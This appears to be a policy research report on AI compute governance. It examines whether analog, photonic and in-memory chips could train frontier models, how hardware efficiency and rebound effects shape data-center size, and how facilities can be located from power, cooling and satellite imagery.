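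## Whether analog, photonic and in-memory chips can train frontier models

Chips that could only run AI models, not train them, would leave controls on training largely intact, but governments would lose some control over how people use finished models. A company short of GPUs because of export controls, for example, could run more AI agents on hardware the controls don't cover. Running models is a large part of AI computing. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues) puts inference at 90% of the energy that commercial AI deployments use. Chips that could also train models would be a bigger problem, because a developer could then do without GPUs altogether.

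So far, researchers have mostly used analog, photonic and in-memory chips to run small models trained on digital computers. They have also trained some networks directly on such chips, but those networks were far smaller than frontier models.

### Multiplying with currents and with light

The core of an analog in-memory chip is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The weights are the cells' conductances (how easily current flows through them), and each input is a voltage on one row. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the wire they share. The current at the end of column *i* is therefore

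Iᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Vⱼ

where G stands for the conductances and V for the voltages. If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts and the cells have conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens, the column carries 10 + 2 = 12 microamps. A conductance can't be negative, so designers commonly represent a weight as the difference between two cells.

An in-memory array of 1,000 by 1,000 cells performs a million multiplications at once without moving the weights. This can save time and energy because, as Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues explain in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, the time and energy AI computation takes depend largely on moving data between memory and processor.

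Photonic chips come in several designs. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) describes one from Nokia Bell Labs. Laser light enters the chip, and an attenuator dims it according to the input. The chip then splits the beam in two and dims each half by a different amount. Two photodetectors turn the halves into electric currents, and the difference between the currents is the input multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. Adding several such products gives a weighted sum of the inputs.

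*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares designs for photonic chips. All five researchers work at Lightelligence, a company that makes photonic processors. Some chips split a beam of light and recombine it so that the waves reinforce or cancel each other. These chips are easy to reprogram but take up a lot of space. Others use tiny rings that each respond to one wavelength. These are compact but sensitive to heat. Diffractive chips compute by letting light spread through a fixed structure. They need very little power but are hard to reprogram, which makes them a poor fit for training.

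### Noise, conversion and loading

A digital chip rounds every signal to a 0 or a 1, which removes small disturbances, but in an analog chip those disturbances become errors in the answer. These errors also make it harder for an inspector to verify a computation by repeating it. A number with 4 bits of precision has 16 possible levels and one with 8 bits has 256, so each extra bit halves the gap between the levels a chip must distinguish. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the company's post about its photonic processor, says the energy used by photonic computation rises at least exponentially with precision. Photonic systems that run at more than 10 billion samples a second have mostly reached only 3 to 5 bits.

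The rest of the computer is digital, so inputs have to pass through a digital-to-analog converter and outputs through an analog-to-digital one. Longer sums need more bits to record exactly. The sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights needs about 8 + 8 + 10 = 26 bits. An output converter that precise would be slow and use a lot of power, so designers use a coarser one and lose the smallest differences. Lightmatter's engineers recover some of them by amplifying the signal before conversion, at the risk of cutting off the largest values.

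Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication. An array of 1,000 by 1,000 cells performs 500 multiplications for each conversion, compared with 32 for a 64 by 64 array. But larger arrays have longer wires, whose resistance distorts the result. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) limits its arrays to 64 by 64 for this reason.

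The array must also be loaded with the model's weights. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, a review of one of the main types of memory cell, explains that an ordinary neural network suits a crossbar because the chip can store the weights once and reuse them for the whole life of the model. A 1,000 by 1,000 array holds a million weights at one cell per weight, so a frontier model with a trillion parameters needs a million arrays, or two million if each weight takes a pair of cells.

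The alternative is to keep the model in ordinary memory and load one block of weights at a time. The chip then has to fetch every weight, which in-memory computing was meant to avoid. It can process many inputs with each block before loading the next, but GPUs already do that. It would also need fast memory beside it, probably the same scarce high-bandwidth memory that GPUs use.

Photonic chips could hardly hold all of a frontier model's weights at once, because their components are so large. Lightmatter's processor has four cores that each hold 128 by 128 weights, and each core measures 14 by 25 millimeters, according to Physics World. Holding a trillion weights would take 61 million cores, covering about 21,000 square meters. The company's engineers think they could fit 512 by 512 units on a single chip, but holding a trillion weights would still take 3.8 million of those chips.

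Even running a trained language model requires an in-memory chip to keep rewriting its cells. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a step called attention compares each new token with stored data about the earlier ones, and these data change with every token. Leroux and colleagues consider memory that keeps its contents without power unsuitable for this because it is too slow, uses too much energy and wears out too soon.

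### What training adds

Running a model takes one forward pass, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and hands the result to the next layer. Training surrounds the forward pass with further work. The computer compares the output with the desired one and sends the error back through the layers:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₗ)

Here δₗ is the error assigned to layer *l*, Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the next layer's weight matrix with rows and columns exchanged, zₗ is the layer's weighted sum, σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The computer then adjusts the weights:

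Wₗ ← Wₗ − η δₗ aₗ₋₁ᵀ

where aₗ₋₁ is the layer's input from the forward pass and η, the learning rate, is a small number. For a standard language model the whole cycle takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for the forward pass alone.

A crossbar can easily multiply by the transposed weight matrix in the backward pass, by applying voltages to the columns and reading the rows. Photonic chips have more trouble with the backward pass. Ashtiani and colleagues identify the nonlinear function and its derivative as the parts that are difficult to build with optical components.

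Weight updates are a problem for both. Suppose weights range from −1 to 1 and a typical update is 0.0001. A 4-bit cell has levels about 0.13 apart, so it would take more than a thousand updates in the same direction to move the weight by one level, and the cell can't store their running total until then. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, say that training in memory typically needs cells with at least 8 bits, while many promising types offer about 4. They use several arrays, each of which learns to correct the error left by the previous ones. This method beat earlier analog training methods on standard image classification benchmarks, but it requires extra hardware.

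Memory cells also wear out as they are rewritten. A training run that processes 10 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million updates every weight a million times. If 1,000 blocks of weights shared one array, and the chip loaded each block twice for every batch, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, every cell would be written 2 billion times. Some kinds of memory tolerate frequent writing much better, including the capacitor-based "gain cells" that Leroux and colleagues use. But the charge in these cells leaks away, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds in their silicon version, so the chip would have to keep refreshing any weights stored in them.

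Training needs much more memory than running a finished model. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, a more precise copy of them, the gradients and the two averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 terabytes for training, compared with one terabyte to run the finished model with 8-bit weights. Training also needs further memory to store values from the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

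One way around these obstacles is to split the work between analog and digital hardware. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this hybrid approach as promising, with analog arrays doing the large matrix multiplications and digital logic doing the sensitive sums and weight updates. But it describes analog training that works across many kinds of model as an open problem. A developer using a hybrid would also still need digital chips, though perhaps fewer of them.

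### Experiments with running models

Two photonic companies, including Lightmatter, published papers in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's processor ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model from 2018) and a program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also reports running NanoGPT, a small text generator, on a dataset of Shakespeare's writing. The processor uses a 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. Liu and colleagues report that the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, without retraining.

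Lightmatter's processor is the most convincing evidence so far that a photonic chip can run ordinary AI models, but it is less energy-efficient than an H100 GPU. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion per joule at 16 bits, going by its peak speed and rated power. Lightmatter's processor is an early design with older electronics, so later ones may do better.

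*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes the PACE chip from the other company, Lightelligence. The chip multiplies a 64-by-64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. Lightelligence tested it on Ising problems, which ask for the best combination of many linked yes-or-no choices, and Liu and colleagues report that it was about a hundred times as fast as commercial GPUs. Each step in solving such a problem depends on the previous one, so a short delay matters more than a high total rate of calculation. The total rate matters more in training a large model, because the computer can process millions of tokens in parallel.

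Kalinin and colleagues at Microsoft built a machine that computes with light and analog electronics. Tiny LEDs represent the inputs, a panel of adjustable pixels holds the weights, and photodetectors add up the light. Analog electronics then apply the nonlinear function and feed the result back to the LEDs. The loop repeats about every 20 nanoseconds until the signals settle, with no digital conversion between passes. The machine holds 256 weights at 9 bits, or 4,096 if it works through them in batches. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using networks that the researchers had trained on a digital simulation of the machine before copying the weights over. In the 256-weight version, the simulation and the hardware chose the same label for 99.8% of the images.

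A digital computer still did most of the arithmetic. It first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16, which takes 12,544 multiplications, while the optical loop needed only about 2,300, in roughly nine rounds of 256. Microsoft projects an efficiency of 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times that of leading GPUs, for a machine with 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the existing one holds at once. Even the largest version the researchers envisage would hold only 2 billion weights.

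Leroux and colleagues designed gain-cell arrays for the attention step of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but they have only simulated the chip. The arrays store data at 3 bits and read results at 5. After the researchers adapted the model to the hardware, it averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public version of GPT-2. A simulated version with 1.5 billion parameters fell a little further behind its public counterpart. The researchers estimate that the arrays would use a 70,000th of the energy an H100 uses for attention. But attention is only part of the work of running a model, and they did all the training in software, with the backward pass at full precision.

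The resistive-memory chip from Peking University improves precision by repeatedly correcting an approximate answer. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, use it to solve equations of the form *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known matrix and *x* is the unknown. An imprecise analog circuit produces an approximate solution. The system then calculates how far *Ax* is from *b*, uses the same circuit to solve for a correction, and repeats. If each round removed seven-eighths of the remaining error, eight rounds would add 24 bits of precision. TMTPost (2025) reports that the chip reached 24 bits.

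According to the same article, the chip has 100 to 1,000 times the speed and energy efficiency of leading GPUs on certain scientific tasks, such as separating the signals that many antennas receive in a wireless system. According to a more cautious report carried by Peking University (2025), it could become 1,000 times as fast with future improvements. However, solving equations isn't the main work of a neural network, and repeated correction is much less attractive for a plain multiplication that a GPU can do in one step.

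LightGen is a Chinese optical chip that generates images. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having millions of photonic neurons. Zhang, in the South China Morning Post, reports that it outperformed Nvidia's leading hardware more than a hundredfold in speed and energy efficiency. That comparison covers image and video generation, so it doesn't show that the design would work for a language model. The team's SJTU OPTICompt Lab says it also developed a training algorithm for optical generative models, but such an algorithm can run on an ordinary computer, so it doesn't show that the chip can train models.

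### Experiments with training on the chip

Researchers have a good reason to train on the chip itself, because the weights can then adapt to its flaws. No two analog chips are exactly alike. The review *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* explains that weights trained on a digital computer can lose much of their accuracy on a physical chip because of manufacturing differences, heat and interference between components.

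The Nokia chip demonstrates this on a very small scale. Its network has 24 weights, 16 in one layer and 8 in the next. Ashtiani and colleagues trained it to compute XOR, a logic function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and to sort points on a square into two classes. For the sorting task, they trained on 50 of 200 points and reached up to 92.5% accuracy. When they trained the network digitally and transferred the weights to the chip, accuracy varied widely from trial to trial. Training on the chip gave about the same accuracy and consistency as running everything on a digital computer.

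Ashtiani and colleagues describe their training as end-to-end on the chip, although a microcontroller stored the data and calculated the last nonlinear step and the error. They say that a large general-purpose photonic processor able to compete with GPUs "seems to be a distant goal".

Other groups have trained somewhat larger photonic networks. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review, lists one that reached 96.33% accuracy on handwritten digits. It used direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to every layer through fixed connections instead of passing it back layer by layer. The review also lists 92.19% on the same task for a system that propagated errors optically, and 93.3% on a classic dataset of iris flowers. Digital computers had practically solved the digit task by the early 2000s.

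In-memory hardware could help train a model without storing its weights. Second-order training algorithms take account of how the gradient changes, so they can make better updates. They require a lot of computation because they involve solving large matrix equations, which is what the Peking University chip does. The review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) cites a December 2025 paper on the first use of in-memory analog computing to train deep neural networks with a second-order method. A chip of this kind would assist digital processors, which would still do the forward and backward passes.

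*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, 2026) makes the boldest claim. 1,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) is about the 16-bit peak rate of an H100, and the paper describes a "near-term pathway" to large-scale training. In a homodyne design, one beam of light carries the inputs and another carries the weights. The two interfere at a detector, which measures their product and can add up successive products.

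The weights arrive as a stream of light, so no memory cell on the photonic chip wears out, and changing a weight only means changing a number in digital memory. That removes one of the main obstacles to training. But fetching and converting the weights for each use takes energy, and the multiplications still have to be precise enough to produce useful gradients. Zhou's result makes raw speed look like less of a barrier, though it doesn't yet include a large model trained with light.

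### How far this is from frontier training

The largest open models have about a trillion parameters. The devices in these experiments work on a very different scale:

| Device | Neural network on the device | Where training took place |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic processor (Lightmatter) | Standard models, 65,536 weights at a time | Digital computer |
| PACE (Hua and colleagues) | None in the Ising tests | No training |
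| Analog optical computer (Kalinin and colleagues) | 256 weights, or 4,096 in batches | Digital computer |
| In-memory attention (Leroux and colleagues) | Attention step of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, simulated | Digital computer |
| Resistive-memory solver (Zuo and colleagues) | None; it solves matrix equations | No training |
| Nokia photonic chip (Ashtiani and colleagues) | 24 weights | Mostly on the chip |

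The amount of computation is a fairer test than weight counts, which exaggerate the gap a little because a chip can work through a large model in pieces. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about 145 days for 10²⁶ operations. If Lightmatter's processor could handle every step of training and ran at the same fraction of its peak speed as an H100, matching that cluster would take about 305,000 processors. They would draw 24 megawatts, compared with 14 for the GPUs alone, so a government that can find the GPU cluster could also find this one.

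Later chips will be better, and the projections from Microsoft and others would change the result completely if they came true. But besides a fast multiplier, a developer would need evidence that a large transformer trains to the same quality as on GPUs, on a system with enough memory and fast enough links between chips. None of these experiments attempted to show that, and a developer about to spend billions of dollars on a training run would probably want to see it done at an intermediate scale first.

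Inference hardware could still do part of training. Developers now improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts requires only forward passes, which can take up much of the computation when tasks are long. An efficient inference chip could run those passes while GPUs computed the weight updates.

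The inference chips would have to load new weights after each round of updates, which rules out designs that store a model permanently. A photonic design that streams its weights from digital memory would handle the reloading better. Analog noise would also make the inference chips' copy of the model behave slightly differently from the GPUs' copy, which can destabilize training. If developers split training in this way, a regulator who counted only GPUs would underestimate the computation used to train a model, possibly by a large factor, but could still find the GPUs.

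## Whether more efficient hardware would make AI data centers smaller

When a machine becomes more efficient, each use costs less, so people usually use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. If efficiency rises by a factor of *g* and use rises by a factor of *u*, energy consumption changes by a factor of *u*/*g*. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, for example, consumption halves if use rises fivefold and doubles if use rises twentyfold. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased coal consumption by making steam power worth using in more places.

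The size of the largest AI data centers depends on how much computation the richest developers want to buy, so a rebound in demand matters a great deal to whether more efficient hardware would shrink them. Rebound can't change the power needed for a particular training run, though, because the amount of computation stays the same. That power requirement matters if someone wants to reproduce last year's best model in a small building.

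The largest sites can grow while the power needed for a given training run falls, much as the performance and access effects occur together in the model by Pilz and colleagues. As an example of the access effect, the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Meanwhile, the largest developers raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widened their lead in compute. The basic model does not predict this because it takes each developer's budget as given.

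### The power needed for a fixed run

The average power of a training run is

power = operations / (operations per joule × running time)

Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

These GPUs fill 12,500 servers, which draw up to 10.2 kilowatts each, or 128 megawatts in total. This example is close to a real model, Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations and about 110 megawatts.

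Scaling down from 110 megawatts gives the power for smaller runs, again over 100 days:

| Training run | On H100s | On a system 10 times as efficient | On a system 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty limit, 10²⁴ operations | 300 kW | 30 kW | 3 kW |
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ | 3 MW | 300 kW | 30 kW |
| 2023 US reporting threshold, 10²⁶ | 31 MW | 3 MW | 300 kW |
| Grok 3, 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 110 MW | 11 MW | 1.1 MW |

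A tenfold gain in efficiency would bring the power needed for a run like Grok 3's close to 10 megawatts, roughly the size of the smallest site that outside observers can reliably find. Runs at the two lower thresholds already need less power than that on H100s, so a government that wants to enforce those limits also has to track the chips.

A developer can also use less power by training for longer. With H100s and only 10 megawatts, the Grok 3 run would take about three years, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. With hardware ten times as efficient, the same site could finish the run in 110 days. A developer that had this hardware and kept all 110 megawatts could instead perform 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in the original 100 days.

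The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. A developer starting from scratch would therefore need more power, or more time, than the table suggests. An imitator who already knew what worked could skip many of the experiments.

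### From the chip to the whole data center

The table assumes that the entire system becomes ten or a hundred times as efficient. Claims about novel chips usually concern one step, such as matrix multiplication. If that step uses a share *f* of the energy and becomes *k* times as efficient, then

total gain = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Amdahl's law applies to energy as well as time. If one step uses half of a computation's energy and becomes a hundred times as efficient, the whole computation becomes only about twice as efficient.

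The result depends heavily on *f*. Epoch AI has broken down the power use of a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load. For every watt the GPUs use, the servers as a whole use 1.53. Switches and other computing equipment multiply that figure by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The facility uses 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs use, so the GPUs' share is 41%.

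Other published figures are higher. Ritchie says in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that GPUs can use 50% to 60% of the energy in the largest data centers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the energy share of whole servers at about 75% in large sites built for AI, compared with the 63% that Epoch AI's factors imply. Epoch AI's numbers come from specifications, and its cooling figure varies with the type of equipment, so a range of 40% to 60% for GPUs seems reasonable.

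Computers that give off less heat also need less cooling. The GPUs' share of the power used by computing equipment alone is therefore more useful for judging the effect of a change of chip. That share is 57% by Epoch AI's factors.

| Share of energy the improvement covers | Total gain if that step is 10 times as efficient | Total gain if it is 100 times as efficient | Power for the Grok 3 run in the second case |
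|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 65 MW |
| 57% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 48 MW |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 12 MW |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 2 MW |

Replacing every GPU with a chip a hundred times as efficient would cut the power for the Grok 3 run by a little more than half. The hundredfold improvement would have to apply to 91% of the energy the run uses to bring the power down to 11 megawatts.

Even 57% is probably too high for an analog or photonic multiplier, because a GPU also spends energy on memory and on moving data. If, for illustration, multiplication took half of the GPU's energy, *f* would be about 0.29 and the total gain would be 1.4. If attention took a tenth of a system's energy, even the 70,000-fold saving that Leroux and colleagues expect from their attention arrays would reduce the total by only a tenth.

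The formula can also underestimate the gain, because it holds everything except the improved step constant. If one new chip did the work of many GPUs, a data center might also need fewer servers, processors and switches. Some of that equipment would remain, since data would still have to get to the chip and back. It is hard to say how much before anyone has built such a system at scale.

### What has happened to the largest sites

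Leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, doubling in efficiency about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI also estimates that the power used by frontier training runs has still grown 2.1-fold a year since 2010. Over ten years, better hardware cut the power needed for a given amount of training by a factor of 12, lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of 8, and longer runs by a factor of 4. Together these cut it by a factor of nearly 400, but developers increased the amount of training by more than that, so the power used by frontier runs rose.

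In the two years between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training became more power-efficient, but the power that a leading developer used still rose. Grok 3 took 17 times as many operations as GPT-4 and almost six times as much power, 110 megawatts compared with 19. At Grok 3's ratio of operations to power, GPT-4 would have needed less than 7 megawatts, a reduction of almost two-thirds.

The largest data centers have grown in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has risen 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power has doubled every ten months, or risen 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.4, the same as the yearly gain in chip efficiency. So developers seem to have used the entire efficiency gain for extra computation and also added power.

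The match is partly luck. The capacity trend rests on only ten observations, and when Epoch AI simulated the errors in its data, the yearly growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers a longer period (2019 to 2025) and over 500 machines, points the same way. It finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their power every year.

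Builders plan even larger data centers. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have about 2,263 megawatts for computing equipment in 2028, more than twice as much as today's largest site, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It also expects no site to clearly exceed Colossus 2's computing capacity until the second half of 2027.

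Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product of these factors is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending contributes about three-quarters of the increase and performance per dollar contributes the rest.

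That makes it hard to say how much of the growth is strictly rebound. Ostrovsky argues that larger, more capable models have attracted enough customers to outweigh the savings from efficiency. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. But developers might have built larger data centers even if chips had not improved, because they expected scale to pay off. Efficiency gains of this size have not made sites smaller, though a sudden hundredfold gain might not have the same result.

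### Better algorithms have the same effect

A better training method also reduces the power needed for a given capability, and it works on GPUs that developers already own. Barnett cites estimates of such progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ so much because researchers measure different things and have little data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three estimates near the low end: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* derived its estimate from the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, by trying to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

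The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each level of capability, the post identifies the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the compute required fell. A weighted average of the results implies that the compute required halves every two months.

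In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho estimates that progress is most likely about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and little public data covers reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. One critic argued that an assumption in Ho's earlier work could have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

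Ho also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. Such data can come from distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps imitators most, since somebody has to train the stronger model first.

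Another part of the progress may be available only to large developers. In one experiment Ho describes, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains generally grow with scale, small developers' gains are lower than the headline rates. This is uncertain because the experiments stopped far below frontier scale.

Even the slow estimates of algorithmic progress are fast compared with hardware improvement. Suppose a capability takes 110 megawatts to train today, and chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, the same capability would take about 26 megawatts after one year and 6 after two. At Ho's best guess, it would take 8 megawatts after one year and about 0.6 after two.

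Replacing every GPU with a chip a hundred times as efficient would make the whole system 2.3 times as efficient. On the same scale, that gain equals about nine months of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, or about four months at Ho's rate. A hundredfold gain for the whole system would equal about four years of progress at the threefold rate, or about two years at Ho's.

Restricting compute might not slow this progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the original papers, so the true requirements, including failed attempts, were probably higher.

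### When rebound would fail

The most important exception is hardware that saves energy without saving much money. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, for four years. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $3,600, or 11% of the total. Now suppose a new chip has the same price and speed but uses a hundredth of the power. The same budget would buy only 12% more computation, and the data center would draw about 1% as much power as before, so it would shrink unless the budget grew enormously.

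Designers used past efficiency gains mainly to make chips faster rather than to reduce their power use. Epoch AI finds that power per GPU has risen by a few percent a year even as efficiency improved. The same could happen with novel chips, and several of the photonic designs are meant to be fast as well as low-power. A regulator assessing a new chip should therefore consider both the price and the energy use per operation.

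Companies short of electricity would have a reason to use the power they saved to run more chips. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have held up construction. But companies could add chips only as fast as manufacturers could produce them. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. At the current rate, the industry would need about five years to increase its output a hundredfold.

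Capital could run out too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Two more years at that rate would raise its spending from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion, so the growth will have to slow. On present hardware trends, slower spending would be more likely to stop data centers from growing than to shrink them. If budgets stayed flat, a dollar would buy 49% more computation each year, but chips would become only 40% more efficient, so the power needed to run each year's purchases would rise by about 6% annually.

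Developers might also stop wanting more computation, for instance if larger training runs no longer produced better models. Training clusters could then get smaller as hardware improved, but companies would still need large sites to serve their users.

Total power could keep growing without individual sites getting larger. Ostrovsky notes that a frontier training run might need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7. Developers could then link several data centers by fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would average more than 800 megawatts each and would still be easy to find. In *What you need to know about AI data centers* (November 2025), Epoch AI expects most developers to keep training at single sites for at least two years.

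Developers who wanted to avoid detection would use more efficient hardware to make their data centers smaller. Law-abiding developers would do the same under a fixed limit on training compute, because they couldn't legally use the efficiency gain for a larger training run. A rebound in compute use therefore doesn't help a government enforce such a limit.

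## Finding large AI facilities by their power, heat and buildings

To enforce a limit on training compute, a government has to find undeclared facilities. Heat is the clue that depends least on the type of chip. Whatever chips it uses, a computer turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, because it stores almost none of the energy and does no mechanical work apart from turning its fans.

Removing that heat takes bulky equipment. If fans cool a 10-megawatt data center with air that warms by 10°C, each kilogram of air carries away about 10 kilojoules, so the fans have to move roughly 1,000 kilograms, or more than 800 cubic meters, every second. Evaporating water removes much more heat per kilogram, but a site that relied on it would still lose about 350 cubic meters of water a day. Operators typically release the heat instead of using it, according to *The AI boom is giving data center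 waste heat a second life* (Daftari, 2026).

### What is visible from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, line its sides. A nearby substation connects it to the grid. An operator who replaced every GPU with a photonic processor but used just as much power would still need all three.

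The features that identify a data center vary from place to place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors, and that water-cooled chillers usually are. Most of the equipment is visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, but seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires about 30 centimeters. A building of the right size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

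Satellite images are good for checking a company's claims about a known site. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. But the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or monitoring their operation after construction.

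Thermal images can help with the second problem. SatVu (2025), a British company, released one of a Texas data center, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, that shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active or idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data center may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. The satellite that probably took the Texas image failed in December 2023, but SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that its successor is now working. In April 2026 the new satellite photographed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude.

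Less detailed thermal data are much less useful. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a study that used 13 years of thermal satellite images to examine 12 data centers near Tokyo. Ground temperatures directly over the sites hardly changed at night, and whole clusters of sites warmed by less than 0.3°C. During the day, the sites were about 2°C cooler than before because their roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. A survey of ground temperatures would therefore have missed these data centers. Thermal images seem more useful for examining a suspect site closely than for searching a country.

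### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases before checking satellite images. For example, it learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Researchers then searched images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI also gets details from local permits. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and their capacity.

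The next step is to estimate power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a useful clue because there is often little direct information about power. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

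computing equipment power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = computing equipment power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

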